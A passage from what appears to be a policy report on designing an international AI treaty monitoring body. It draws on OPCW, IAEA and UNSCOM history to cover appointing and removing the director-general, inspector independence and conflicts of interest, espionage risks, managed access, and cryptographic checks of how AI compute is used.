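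A cooling-off period before appointment would prevent a lab from moving an employee straight onto the board, and one after a member's term would prevent it from rewarding a helpful member with a job. Models become outdated within a year, so after two years a former member's inside knowledge would have lost much of its value. But a researcher who had to spend two years away from frontier work before joining would also arrive with outdated knowledge. A shorter wait before appointment and a longer one afterwards would be a better compromise, as long as the board paid members enough to accept it. Neither wait would help much if a former employee kept shares in the lab.

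### The objection that nobody elected them

A government can argue that its delegate answers to ministers, who in a democracy answer to voters, while a professor or charity director answers to nobody bound by the treaty. The United States could therefore object to such a person voting on whether to open a data centre in Texas to inspectors. Pointing out that many governments on the board were never elected does not answer this objection, since the American government was elected.

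Supporters of independent members can reply that states often deliberately give limited powers to unelected people, such as judges. The 117 votes for the UN panel gave its members this kind of authority, but only for a yearly report. A state that voted for the list has not agreed to let the same people judge its companies. Members who vote on inspections would need authority from the treaty itself, fixed terms, and a procedure for removing them for misconduct.

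The strength of scientists' claim to a vote depends on the decision. They have a good claim to vote on whether a data centre's logs are consistent with the operator's explanation. Their claim is weaker when the board sets a computing threshold, which requires a judgement about how much risk to accept, and weaker still when it considers penalties. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that even choosing which risks to study is a political decision, so no treaty could completely separate technical questions from political ones. A treaty could still list the decisions on which independent members vote.

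Civil-society groups have a different claim to a place, because they speak for people affected by the board's decisions. Some represent their members well, but others speak mainly for their donors. Giving these groups a right to complain avoids most of this problem, because the body would have to investigate each complaint and reply, but would not have to agree.

Independent scientists probably have the strongest case for a vote on whether to stop an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule, the six independents on the hypothetical 21-member board could ensure that an inspection went ahead, but they could not punish anyone for its findings. A frontier state might still refuse to let six unelected people decide this, but the decision would then fall to other governments, many of them its rivals.

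## Appointing and protecting the director-general and the inspectors

A board can vote only on the cases that reach it, and the secretariat largely decides which ones do. Staff choose which data centres to visit first, which gaps in a log to follow up and how to word their findings. A state that controlled those choices could hide a training run from the board, even if the treaty had divided the board's seats fairly.

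The OPCW leaves inspection planning to its staff but divides the authority among several people. In 2002 an inspection plan was valid only if the director-general, the deputy and the directors of verification and of the inspectorate had all signed it, according to the OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002). José Bustani, the organisation's first director-general, circulated that document to defend his record. He recalled in it that he had resisted a text that would have taken inspection planning away from the secretariat, because governments could then have influenced or even predicted when inspectors would come. The four signatures made it hard for a director-general to misuse inspections, but no comparable safeguard kept the members from dismissing Bustani in April 2002, three years before his term ended.

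### The dismissal of José Bustani

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, took office in 1997. In May 2000 the plenary re-elected him by acclamation, a year ahead of schedule, for a second term due to last until May 2005. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reported that in early 2002 the United States, with help from Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, asked Brazil to arrange his departure. Brazil replied that it had no say in the matter. American officials then asked Bustani to resign. He told Simons (2013), in *To Ousted Boss, Arms Watchdog Was Seen as an Obstacle in Iraq*, that John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, gave him 24 hours to do so.

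At a special session of the plenary, the American ambassador to the OPCW, Donald Mahley, accused Bustani of overspending, treating staff arbitrarily, and failing to give the Executive Council accurate financial information (Mahley (2002), *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*). The OPCW expected to carry out only 55 per cent of its planned inspections that year. The United States also complained that Bustani had volunteered OPCW inspectors for Iraq, which it considered the Security Council's business, and had threatened punitive inspections in five countries that had criticised him. An American official told Brugger that the final provocation was his attempt to remove the deputy director-general, an Australian.

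Mahley's most awkward evidence was a private message dated 5 April, in which Bustani apparently offered to give the deputy's post to an American, "freely chosen by the United States", if the special session could be avoided. In a letter to foreign ministers the same day, Bustani said he would give the large contributors no special treatment.

Bustani blamed the missing inspections on inadequate budgets and late payments, including American ones. He said that the auditors had reported no impropriety and that every head of administration since 1993 had been an American nominated by Washington. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), he said his real offence was treating all members alike. He had insisted on the same access for inspectors everywhere, refused to give one member he did not name copies of every inspection report, and tried to bring Iraq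 into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iraqi membership would have led to OPCW inspections there while Washington was considering an invasion.

Bustani may have been both a poor manager and an obstacle to American policy. No outside inquiry settled the question before the vote, because the United States turned down his offer of one. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, tried to review the OPCW's management in May 2002, but officials at the organisation and the State Department limited its access.

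The outcome depended on how the two bodies counted abstentions. In March, the Executive Council voted on an American motion calling on Bustani to resign. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained. Abstentions count against a proposal in the Council, so the motion fell short of the 28 votes it needed. The plenary needed only two thirds of those voting for or against, and on 22 April it dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

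The 48 governments that voted to remove Bustani were a third of the OPCW's 145 members but 87 per cent of those that voted for or against. According to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002), they included most European countries, Japan and India. Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico, Russia and Belarus voted against. Bustani would have kept his job if 18 of the 43 abstaining governments, which included France, Kenya and South Africa, had voted no. Three weeks before the vote, he had warned ministers that abstaining would help the motion.

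Money probably influenced some of those governments. The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that the Americans had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of their dues if Bustani stayed. Bustani said the United States still owed six million euros for that year and asked the members whether the organisation's independence was "this cheap".

He took the case to the ILO's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international organisations. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because a director-general was not a staff member and the decision was political. In July 2003, the tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232*. The judges held that ending an official's fixed term early is an administrative decision, even when the plenary makes it for political reasons.

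The judges accepted that the members had convened the session properly and had broad powers. But they found the stated reason, a "lack of confidence", extremely vague, and Bustani had received no procedural guarantees. They reasoned that if members could dismiss a director-general at will, international officials would be exposed to pressure and political change. Grave misconduct might justify dismissal in exceptional cases, but only after the accused had presented a defence to an independent and impartial body. The tribunal therefore set the decision aside without ruling on Bustani's claim that the threat to withhold money had made it an abuse of power.

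It awarded him the pay he would have earned until May 2005, 50,000 euros for moral injury and 5,000 euros in costs. He had asked for a million euros for the moral injury and meant to give it to an OPCW programme for developing countries. He did not ask for his job back, and by then an Argentine, Rogelio Pfirter, had held it for almost a year. The United States had lost in court, but the director-general had still been replaced, and the OPCW paid the damages.

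### The rules that were missing

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out how members appoint a director-general but not how they may remove one. The OPCW's legal adviser concluded from this that members could not remove one in mid-term (OPCW, *Note by the Director-General Forwarding the Legal Adviser's Opinion*, 2002). The American draft decision relied instead on a clause that lets the plenary decide any matter within the scope of the treaty. The day after the vote, the American ambassador compared the members to shareholders and said that the director-general "serves at their pleasure" (Mahley, *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley*, 2002).

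An AI treaty could prevent this argument by listing the grounds for removal, such as serious misconduct or incapacity, and requiring an independent panel to investigate before anyone votes. It should also require a two-thirds majority of all members, as the OPCW's council does, so that abstaining has the same effect as voting against removal. Under that rule, the United States would have needed 97 votes to dismiss Bustani, about twice as many as it got.

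The timing of judicial review matters as much as the right to it. The tribunal ruled 15 months after the dismissal, too late to protect more than Bustani's income. A treaty could keep a dismissed director-general formally in office until a tribunal ruled, perhaps within 60 days. In the meantime, the board could suspend the director-general on full pay, so that someone suspected of selling model weights, for example, would not stay at work. The deputy would then take over, which gives states a reason to care about the deputy's nationality.

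The OPCW did little to close the gap. Its *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002), which members adopted for Pfirter, let the director-general resign with six months' notice but don't mention dismissal. The plenary was still using these terms, with later adjustments, when it chose the Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior Matter in November 2025, according to the OPCW's *Appointment of the Next Director-General* (2025). UNESCO had been more careful in 1999, when it put a clause recognising the tribunal's jurisdiction in its director-general's contract.

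Strict grounds for removal can keep a bad manager in office. Much of what Mahley alleged was bad management, and a rule that allowed dismissal only for misconduct would have kept the director-general in office until 2005. Members had an easier remedy in 2000, when they could have declined to renew his term. The OPCW later told the tribunal that some members already had doubts then but saw no alternative candidate. They had re-elected him a year early, which left little time to find one.

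### Majorities, terms and the second-term problem

Earlier organisations give more attention to appointing their heads than to removing them. The table sets three of them beside MIRI's draft treaty.

| Body | Who appoints the head | Term | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Executive Council recommends by two thirds of all its members; plenary appoints | Four years, renewable once | Treaty is silent; tribunal requires grave misconduct and a fair hearing |
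| IAEA | Board chooses by two thirds of votes cast; General Conference approves | Four years, with no limit on renewals | Statute is silent |
| United Nations | Security Council recommends, subject to veto; General Assembly appoints | Five years, by custom renewable once | Charter is silent |
| MIRI draft | The United States and China, by consensus | Four years, renewable once | The same two governments may recall the head |

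Requiring a large majority makes it harder for one bloc to install its own candidate, but reaching that majority takes time. In 2025 the OPCW's council needed ten informal polls to narrow eleven candidates to one, according to the Permanent Representation of Germany to the OPCW (2025). A veto can make the delay much longer. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reported that, as of 4 December 2026, the Security Council had held ten polls without agreeing on a successor to Guterres, who had less than a month left in his term. At the World Trade Organization, which tries to decide by consensus, the United States alone held up the appointment of Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala from October 2020 until February 2021, and the organisation had no director-general for about half a year.

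An AI body whose head needed both American and Chinese approval could easily face the same delay. The treaty should specify who runs the secretariat until a head is approved, and give that person full authority to send inspectors. Otherwise, a state expecting an unwelcome inspection could postpone it by rejecting every candidate.

A director-general who wants a second term depends on the governments that decide whether to grant it. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although all 14 other members of the Security Council supported him. Ivonne Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres, has proposed a single five-year term so that the Secretary-General can make hard decisions without worrying about re-election, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. A single term of six or seven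 years would suit an AI monitoring body even better, because learning how frontier labs work takes time. But members could no longer quietly drop a weak director-general after four years, so they would have a greater need for a workable removal procedure.

The second-term problem would be acute under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because either government could refuse the director-general a second term. A director-general who reported a hidden training run in Texas or Shenzhen would have good reason to expect that refusal. Neither government could recall the director-general alone, which is better protection than Bustani had, but the two could agree to recall one who had embarrassed them both. A single term and access to a tribunal would remove most of the danger without taking away either government's veto over the original appointment.

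### The IAEA's director-general and the Russian deputy

A director-general limited to a single term may still want another job. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who has led the IAEA since 2019, has stayed in office while running for UN Secretary-General, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto his candidacy.

On 16 November 2026 Grossi told the IAEA's board in a note that he intended to appoint Alexey Ferapontov, deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator, as deputy director-general for nuclear energy. The note also proposed an American as deputy director-general for management, according to Associated Press' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post*. Ukraine has sanctioned Ferapontov since 2023 because his agency extended Russian regulation to the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine protests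 IAEA chief's plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official as deputy* reported that Greenpeace wrote to the board about the leverage Russia might have over a director-general who needed its support.

UNN's *The head of the IAEA appointed a Russian as his deputy* (2026) reports that Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, appointed Ferapontov despite objections from Ukraine and several Western governments, and that Ferapontov is due to start in early 2027. Grossi replied that he was appointing a person, not a country or a policy. In a BBC interview summarised in UA.News' *Grossi called the appointment of Russian Ferapontov to the IAEA leadership*, he described it as a routine personnel matter and noted that another Russian had held the post before. Interfax-Ukraine's *MFA, Energy Ministry express outrage over appointment of Russian official* reports that the Ukrainian foreign and energy ministries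 have asked the board to have the decision reviewed, but the IAEA's statute and staff regulations leave appointments to the director-general.

The evidence does not show a bargain. Russia's mission in Vienna says that Soviet or Russian officials have traditionally led the department, so Grossi might well have made the same choice even if he had not been campaigning. The department supports nuclear power and does not run inspections. There is also no sign that Grossi gained from the appointment. In the Security Council's poll on 30 November he had seven votes in favour and eight against, three of them from permanent members, though the ballots don't show which ones. But outsiders could not tell an honest appointment from a corrupt one, and IAEA staff at Zaporizhzhia now report on a plant licensed by their new deputy director-general's former agency.

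An AI treaty could require a director-general who seeks another international post to hand over senior appointments, and decisions about the states that will choose who gets the post, until the contest ends. A ban on seeking such posts for two years after leaving office would be stricter, but it might discourage good candidates, since diplomats usually hope for another post.

### Posts that powerful states regard as their own

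The custom Grossi followed is widespread. An American has always led the World Bank and a European the IMF. Bustani noted in 2002 that the OPCW's deputy director-general and director of verification had always come from the Western group, and its head of administration from the United States. In 1992 the UN General Assembly resolved that, as a general rule, nobody should succeed someone from the same country in a senior post. Governments have often ignored this rule. For example, France has supplied every head of UN peacekeeping since 1997.

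Reserved posts give a powerful state some of the informal influence that Stone describes, such as early knowledge of what staff are finding. They may also help keep that state in the organisation. In an AI body, the United States and China would probably each want one of the most important posts, perhaps head of inspections and head of analysis. Each official could then delay a case against his or her own country. During the Congo crisis in 1960, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev went further and proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, one from each of the world's political camps, who would all have had to agree. The proposal failed because most other members wanted a Secretary-General who could act.

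Reserving posts in finance or training would do less harm than reserving the posts of people who choose sites and write findings. For the latter, a treaty could make the General Assembly's rule binding and require open competition. It could also copy the OPCW's requirement of four signatures, provided that the signatories came from different countries and none could delay a plan indefinitely by refusing to sign.

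### Officials who may not take instructions

The duty of independence rests on Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids the Secretary-General and staff to seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority. Each member state also promises not to try to influence them. The Chemical Weapons Convention repeats both rules. The OPCW's staff regulations (2018) also require employees to report any attempt to make them break the rule. Employees may not accept gifts or pay from outside without permission, and they must protect confidential information even after they leave.

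These rules bind staff much more tightly than governments. Bustani argued that the United States had broken them by asking Brazil to recall him, but the treaty sets no penalty for that. Governments can also put pressure on staff who are their own citizens. In the early 1950s, the UN dismissed American employees who had refused to answer a Senate committee's questions about communism. Its administrative tribunal awarded several of them compensation, and in 1954 the International Court of Justice advised that the General Assembly could not refuse to pay.

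The duty is harder to keep for seconded staff, who are lent by their governments. Inspectors hired by the body depend on it for their salary and prospects, while seconded inspectors expect to return to a ministry or national laboratory that will decide their next promotion. The Soviet Union filled most of its UN posts with seconded staff, so an official who displeased Moscow had no career to return to. The UN commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s also relied on seconded inspectors.

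A new organisation that borrowed staff from governments could start work within months, and governments may be the only source of people who know how states hide things. The IAEA still uses "cost-free experts", whose governments pay them. An AI body could let borrowed staff build tools and train colleagues, but have only people on its own payroll choose sites and decide the wording of findings. If it had to use borrowed inspectors in its first years, their governments should promise not to withdraw them before their contracts ended.

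An inspected state can also weaken a team by rejecting its members. States may refuse individual IAEA inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones working in the country. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes nationals of the accusing and accused states from challenge inspection teams. The same rule in an AI treaty would exclude American and Chinese inspectors whenever one country accused the other, and those two countries have most of the people who have managed a frontier training run.

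### Inspectors who come from a lab and may go back

Chemical inspectors can come from armies, universities and thousands of companies, but people with recent experience of training frontier AI models come mainly from a few labs, which are also the employers most likely to want them afterwards. An inspector who hopes to work at a lab in three years may accept its explanation of a gap in the logs a little too readily, even if the lab never offers a bribe.

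Evidence from other fields suggests that the prospect of a job in industry makes some regulators more lenient, but not all. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and to other firms they might have joined. By contrast, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi's *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014) found that more American bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. This fits the idea that companies hire regulators because they understand demanding rules, not to reward them for leniency. An AI inspector is more like a patent examiner, who decides individual cases and often knows which firm is hiring.

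The OPCW normally limits its professional staff to seven years' service, which stops them from becoming a permanent bureaucracy but means that nearly all of them must find another job. Under the same limit, AI inspectors in mid-career would often move to a lab, which would give them a reason to please the labs while inspecting them. Longer contracts, perhaps with a pension that grows steeply after ten years, would weaken that incentive. Inspectors would need to update their knowledge constantly, but a body with regular access to data centres could probably teach them much of what they needed.

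The monitoring body could also pay departing inspectors not to join a lab for a time. Suppose it employed 300 inspectors for seven years each and paid them their full salary for two years after they left. About 43 would leave each year, so it would be paying about 86 former inspectors at any time, and its salary bill for inspectors would rise by 29 per cent. Half pay would halve the cost, but might not stop inspectors from joining a lab that offered them many times a UN salary.

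The body could reduce its dependence on the labs by dividing the work. Data-centre engineers and auditors, who are far more numerous than frontier researchers, could count chips, measure a site's electricity use and check whether records have been altered. Some of them would come from cloud companies with large stakes in labs, so they would need vetting too. A smaller group of former lab researchers could then judge whether an unusual pattern of chip use looked like training. Two of them, formerly at different labs, should sign each judgement, and neither should have worked for the lab under inspection.

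The OPCW's rule on investments would help with recruits who still own shares. OPCW staff may not hold a financial interest in a business if their position would let them benefit the business or profit from it. Applied to AI, the rule would require inspectors to give up shares in any lab the body can inspect, including competitors of the lab under inspection. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so the treaty might have to let an independent trustee hold them until they can be sold.

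The OPCW recently relaxed its seven-year limit because it was losing expertise. Its director-general may now rehire former staff, normally after a break of at least three years, but no more than 20 may serve at once and nobody may return twice (OPCW, 2025). Someone who returned to an AI body after three years at a lab would know current methods that its permanent inspectors had never used. That person should start by inspecting other labs.

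## Keeping inspection from becoming a way to obtain frontier technology

An inspector who had worked in five frontier labs would know things about each that would be valuable to the other four. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI worried that outside evaluators would take their secrets to rivals, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The precautions under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone placed at one lab from working at another at the same time. Governments also worry that an inspector might be working for a foreign intelligence agency.

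### What a rival would want to know

| What an inspector might learn | What a rival could do with it | How long it would stay valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model at once, without its safeguards or the cost of training it | Until better models are widely available, perhaps a year |
| Training methods | Build better models with the chips it already has | Possibly several generations of models |
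| Layout of chips, network and cooling | Copy an efficient design, estimate the owner's capacity or plan sabotage | The life of the data centre |
| Security weaknesses | Break in and take everything else | Until the owner fixes them |
| Unreleased capabilities | Learn what is possible and prepare for it | Until the model's release |

Weights are the easiest of these secrets to use, but also among the easiest to guard. At four bits per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Guards can search for a drive, and a lab can keep inspectors away from the machines that hold the weights. A training method is harder to guard because it may take only a few sentences to explain, and an inspector could memorize it.

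An inspector with unrestricted use of an unreleased model could also start copying its capabilities into another model months before the public had access to it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that copy models' capabilities in this way, often through networks of fraudulent accounts, for a fraction of the development time and cost.

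Inspectors need to learn very little about a lab's technology to enforce a limit on computing. They have to know how many chips ran, for how long and how hard, but not what the resulting model can do. The MIRI draft would also forbid certain kinds of research, and inspectors enforcing such a ban would have to read code and perhaps researchers' notes. A lab therefore risks revealing more to inspectors when a treaty regulates more of the content of AI research.

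### How secrets could leave the body

An individual inspector could steal technology for money or out of loyalty to a country. In the early 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European uranium enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and used the designs in its bomb programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Background checks, searches and limits on what each inspector sees give some protection against theft like Khan's.

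Inspectors' loyalty to the organisation does not prevent leaks through board members' governments. A delegate's job is to report to a foreign ministry, which can pass the report to its spies or its companies. Journalists often quote confidential IAEA reports within hours of the board receiving them, and Iran has long complained of leaks. The only reliable defence is to send the board less information.

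A government could also use the inspectorate as cover for its own intelligence work. Background checks are a weak defence against this too, because the government that vouches for an inspector may be the one running the operation.

Outsiders would also try to break into the monitoring body's systems. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers next door to the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment in their car for hacking its wireless network. AI evaluators have faced less serious attacks. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A monitoring body that held secrets from every lab would be a far more attractive target, which is a good reason to leave raw data at the inspected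 site.

### UNSCOM and American eavesdropping in Iraq

The best-documented case of intelligence use comes from Iraq. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The commission needed specialists within weeks and had little money, so governments lent it most of its inspectors and paid their salaries. The United States also lent a U-2 spy plane, and several governments supplied tips about where to look. With this help, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents, and in 1996 it demolished Iraq's main biological weapons plant.

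Iraqi officials often moved documents and equipment shortly before inspectors arrived. From 1996, inspectors therefore carried radio scanners to listen to the security forces that organised the concealment. UNSCOM could not break the codes itself, so it relied on American, British and Israeli intelligence to interpret the recordings. But the same forces guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States wanted to overthrow, so the recordings could also show how they moved him. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had helped run the operation, said the United States took it over in 1998 and gave UNSCOM little in return.

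American intelligence also ran an operation that UNSCOM's leaders apparently knew nothing about. The commission's cameras at suspected weapons sites sent pictures to Baghdad through relay equipment. American technicians hid antennas in that equipment and used them to intercept Iraqi military communications for almost three years. American newspapers reported on the radio scanners in January 1999, and Barton Gellman revealed the hidden antennas in The Washington Post in March.

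By then the inspectors had already left Iraq, withdrawing in December 1998 hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. In *The Difference Was in the Details* (1999), the military analyst William Arkin found that 49 of 100 targets belonged to the regime itself, such as palaces and secret police, and only 13 were connected with chemical or biological weapons or missiles. He linked the choice of targets to what the Americans had learned through UNSCOM.

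The revelations ended any chance that UNSCOM would return to Iraq, though they were not what drove the inspectors out. Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying for years, usually as an excuse for obstruction, and the revelations showed that the accusation was partly true. Russia and China wanted the commission abolished. Iraq let in no UN weapons inspectors until November 2002, apart from routine IAEA checks on declared nuclear material. For nearly four years Western governments had to guess what Iraq was building, and their guesses were badly wrong.

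In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Its inspectors were UN employees, paid from Iraqi oil revenue that the UN controlled, and they could not take instructions from their governments. Blix recruited from more countries and trained the inspectors himself. He still accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that they not receive the inspectors' findings in exchange.

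The changes seem to have stopped the worst abuses. UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months, and no comparable scandal followed. But the changes also had drawbacks. Hiring inspectors took time, and some of UNSCOM's most experienced people never came back. American officials had less reason to share their best information with an organisation that gave nothing in return. Blix still received tips about dozens of sites, but few led to anything relevant, probably because Iraq no longer had the weapons.

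An AI body that borrowed American staff and monitoring equipment to start work quickly would risk the same abuse. Chinese officials would remember the relay stations and want the right to take apart any American-made device before it entered a data centre in Shenzhen. The United States would want the same right over Chinese equipment in Texas.

### Letting inspectors into centrifuge halls

Inspectors can also do their job without seeing the most valuable equipment. Governments worked out how to do this for uranium enrichment in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project from 1980 to 1983. The project included Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany, as well as inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom, the European atomic agency.

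A centrifuge plant spins uranium gas in thousands of connected machines to concentrate the isotope that fuels reactors. An operator could make uranium for bombs by changing the pipes between the machines. Inspectors who stayed outside the hall could weigh what went in and came out, but might miss such a change. If they went inside, they might learn how to build a centrifuge, the same knowledge Khan had stolen.

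The project combined both kinds of check without requiring inspectors to see inside a centrifuge. They measure the uranium entering and leaving the plant. They also ask to enter the hall at times they choose, and the operator must admit them within two hours. That gives the operator enough time to cover sensitive parts, but not to undo the piping needed for bomb-grade uranium. The inspectors then walk an agreed route with an escort and compare the visible pipes and valves with a record of the approved layout. Where the rules for the plant allow it, they also take measurements or samples.

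The six countries agreed on four to twelve such visits a year for plants of the size they were planning. Other operators have since wanted more secrecy. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels, and after months of argument the IAEA agreed to view the surrounding pipes and valves instead. The method also works only where inspectors know a plant exists. Iran's plant at Natanz was not part of the system until an opposition group exposed it in 2002.

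In a data centre, the network cables are the closest equivalent to the pipes. A large training run needs fast connections between thousands of chips, while chips that serve customers can work in much smaller groups. Inspectors could walk through the halls looking for fast links between clusters that the operator had declared separate, and nobody could recable thousands of chips in two hours. But an operator could stop a training run and delete its records in minutes. The two-hour rule would protect the lab's secrets but also leave the operator time to hide the run, so inspectors would also need logs that the operator could not alter.

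### Managed access and the confidentiality annex

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected state more choice over what to hide. Once a challenge inspection team reaches the country, the state has up to 108 hours to let the team inside the site's perimeter. The two sides negotiate what the team will see. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, switch off computer displays, or ask the inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of entering all. If the state refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove in another way that it is complying.

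Chemical analysis can also be limited to checking whether substances relevant to the treaty are present. The OPCW's instruments can compare a sample with a library of those substances and report only the matches, so a company's secret compound doesn't appear on the screen even though the instrument has measured it.

A separate annex governs what happens to information after the visit. Staff receive confidential information only if they need it for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. If something leaks, the director-general investigates and can waive a staff member's immunity so that a national court can try the case. A commission hears disputes between a member and the organisation about breaches.

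The annex also says that the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff. A chemical company might accept that, but a frontier lab could lose model weights worth far more than a monitoring body's annual budget, and insurers would struggle to price the risk. Labs would therefore put little trust in promises of compensation and care much more about limiting what leaves the building.

Even these protections did not satisfy the United States. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required that samples taken in the country be analysed there. A 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that threatens national security, although the treaty contains no such exception. In July 2001 Donald Mahley, the diplomat who later argued for Bustani's removal, rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons partly because it would endanger confidential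 business information. The negotiations collapsed, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate.

### Refusing a named inspector

A state that cannot hide a secret from inspectors can try to reject the inspectors most likely to understand it. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, the director-general proposes inspectors to each state. The state normally has 30 days to accept or reject them, and can withdraw its acceptance later. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the director-general can take the matter to the board.

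The right to refuse inspectors has a legitimate use. Iraq had no such right, and when it expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors in November 1997, most governments saw only obstruction. In hindsight, Iraq had reasonable grounds to suspect some of the inspectors of spying, although expelling every American also helped it conceal things.

Iran has retaliated by using its right to reject inspectors. In January 2007 it barred 38 of them, a month after the Security Council imposed sanctions on it. According to Rafael Grossi, the group it barred in September 2023 made up about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country and included enrichment experts. Iran did not have to show that any of them had done something wrong. The IAEA could still send other inspectors, but new people take years to learn what a particular plant normally looks like.

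The Chemical Weapons Convention limits this tactic slightly. A state can object to any inspector on the OPCW's list, but it cannot remove anyone from an inspection team after receiving notice of the inspection.

Even a modest right to refuse inspectors could seriously weaken an AI monitoring body. Suppose the body had 100 inspectors, of whom ten had managed a frontier training run. A state that could reject ten without giving reasons could exclude everyone best able to recognise a hidden run. The treaty could prevent this by counting refusals separately for each speciality and, after one or two refusals in any speciality, requiring the state to show its evidence to an independent panel. Labs already want a similar right. In many cases, OpenAI has the right to approve each member of the teams that examine it, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent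 at all* (2026).

### What checks of chip use could prove in 2026

A more ambitious solution is to check a claim about an AI system without looking inside it. In the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the IAEA took this approach to plutonium from nuclear weapons. They developed instruments that could measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only a green or red light. The inspector would learn whether the container held enough plutonium of the right kind, but nothing about the weapon's design. The project ended in 2002 without any inspections.

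Both sides must be able to trust such a device. The inspector has to know that the owner cannot fake a green light, and the owner has to know that no hidden transmitter sends out the rest of the data. One answer is to build many identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which to take apart and which to use.

For AI, the most advanced published example concerns a model's replies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular reply. It works as follows:

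1. The company computes a commitment to the model, a kind of fingerprint that does not reveal the weights.
2. Inspectors test the model for dangerous abilities and keep its fingerprint.
3. Later, they send a question to the service that customers use, and receive a reply with a proof attached.
4. They check the proof against the fingerprint. If the company has replaced the tested model with another, it cannot produce a valid proof.

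Anthropic's researchers ran FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the fingerprint took about 39 minutes to compute and covers roughly 16 million requests. An ordinary processor can check a proof in about 17 seconds, but producing one takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load. At those rates, proving one request in a thousand would add 7 to 9 per cent to a company's chip-time costs. The company must not know in advance which requests inspectors will choose, or it could use the approved model only for those.

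FlashProve would be difficult to use in an inspection for other reasons too. It checks a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while companies normally use faster, less exact arithmetic. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that all 192 replies produced in the normal way differed at least once from the whole-number version's first choice of word fragment. Looser checks would tolerate such differences but prove less. The code is an unmaintained research prototype, and Anthropic has not announced plans to use it in its commercial services.

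Proving what happened during training is harder. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips regularly record fingerprints of the weights they are working on. The owner would keep a full record of the training run, and inspectors would recompute short stretches of it to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. They could do this on a computer that both sides had examined, so the owner would not have to hand over the weights.

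Some chips already have part of the necessary hardware. Nvidia's H100 contains a protected area that even its owner cannot look into, and it can sign a statement about the software it is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that this technology still needs research and development before a regulator or treaty body could rely on it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves a cluster, so the two sides need not trust the same processor. The fingerprints would still need a further check to show whether the owner had obeyed the rules.

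The fingerprinting method does not cover undeclared chips, and FlashProve cannot detect them. A company could prove everything about its declared data centre while training a forbidden model in an undeclared one. Governments would still need to track chip sales and let inspectors visit suspicious buildings, so cryptography can make inspections less intrusive but cannot replace them.

### The terms that evaluators accepted in 2026

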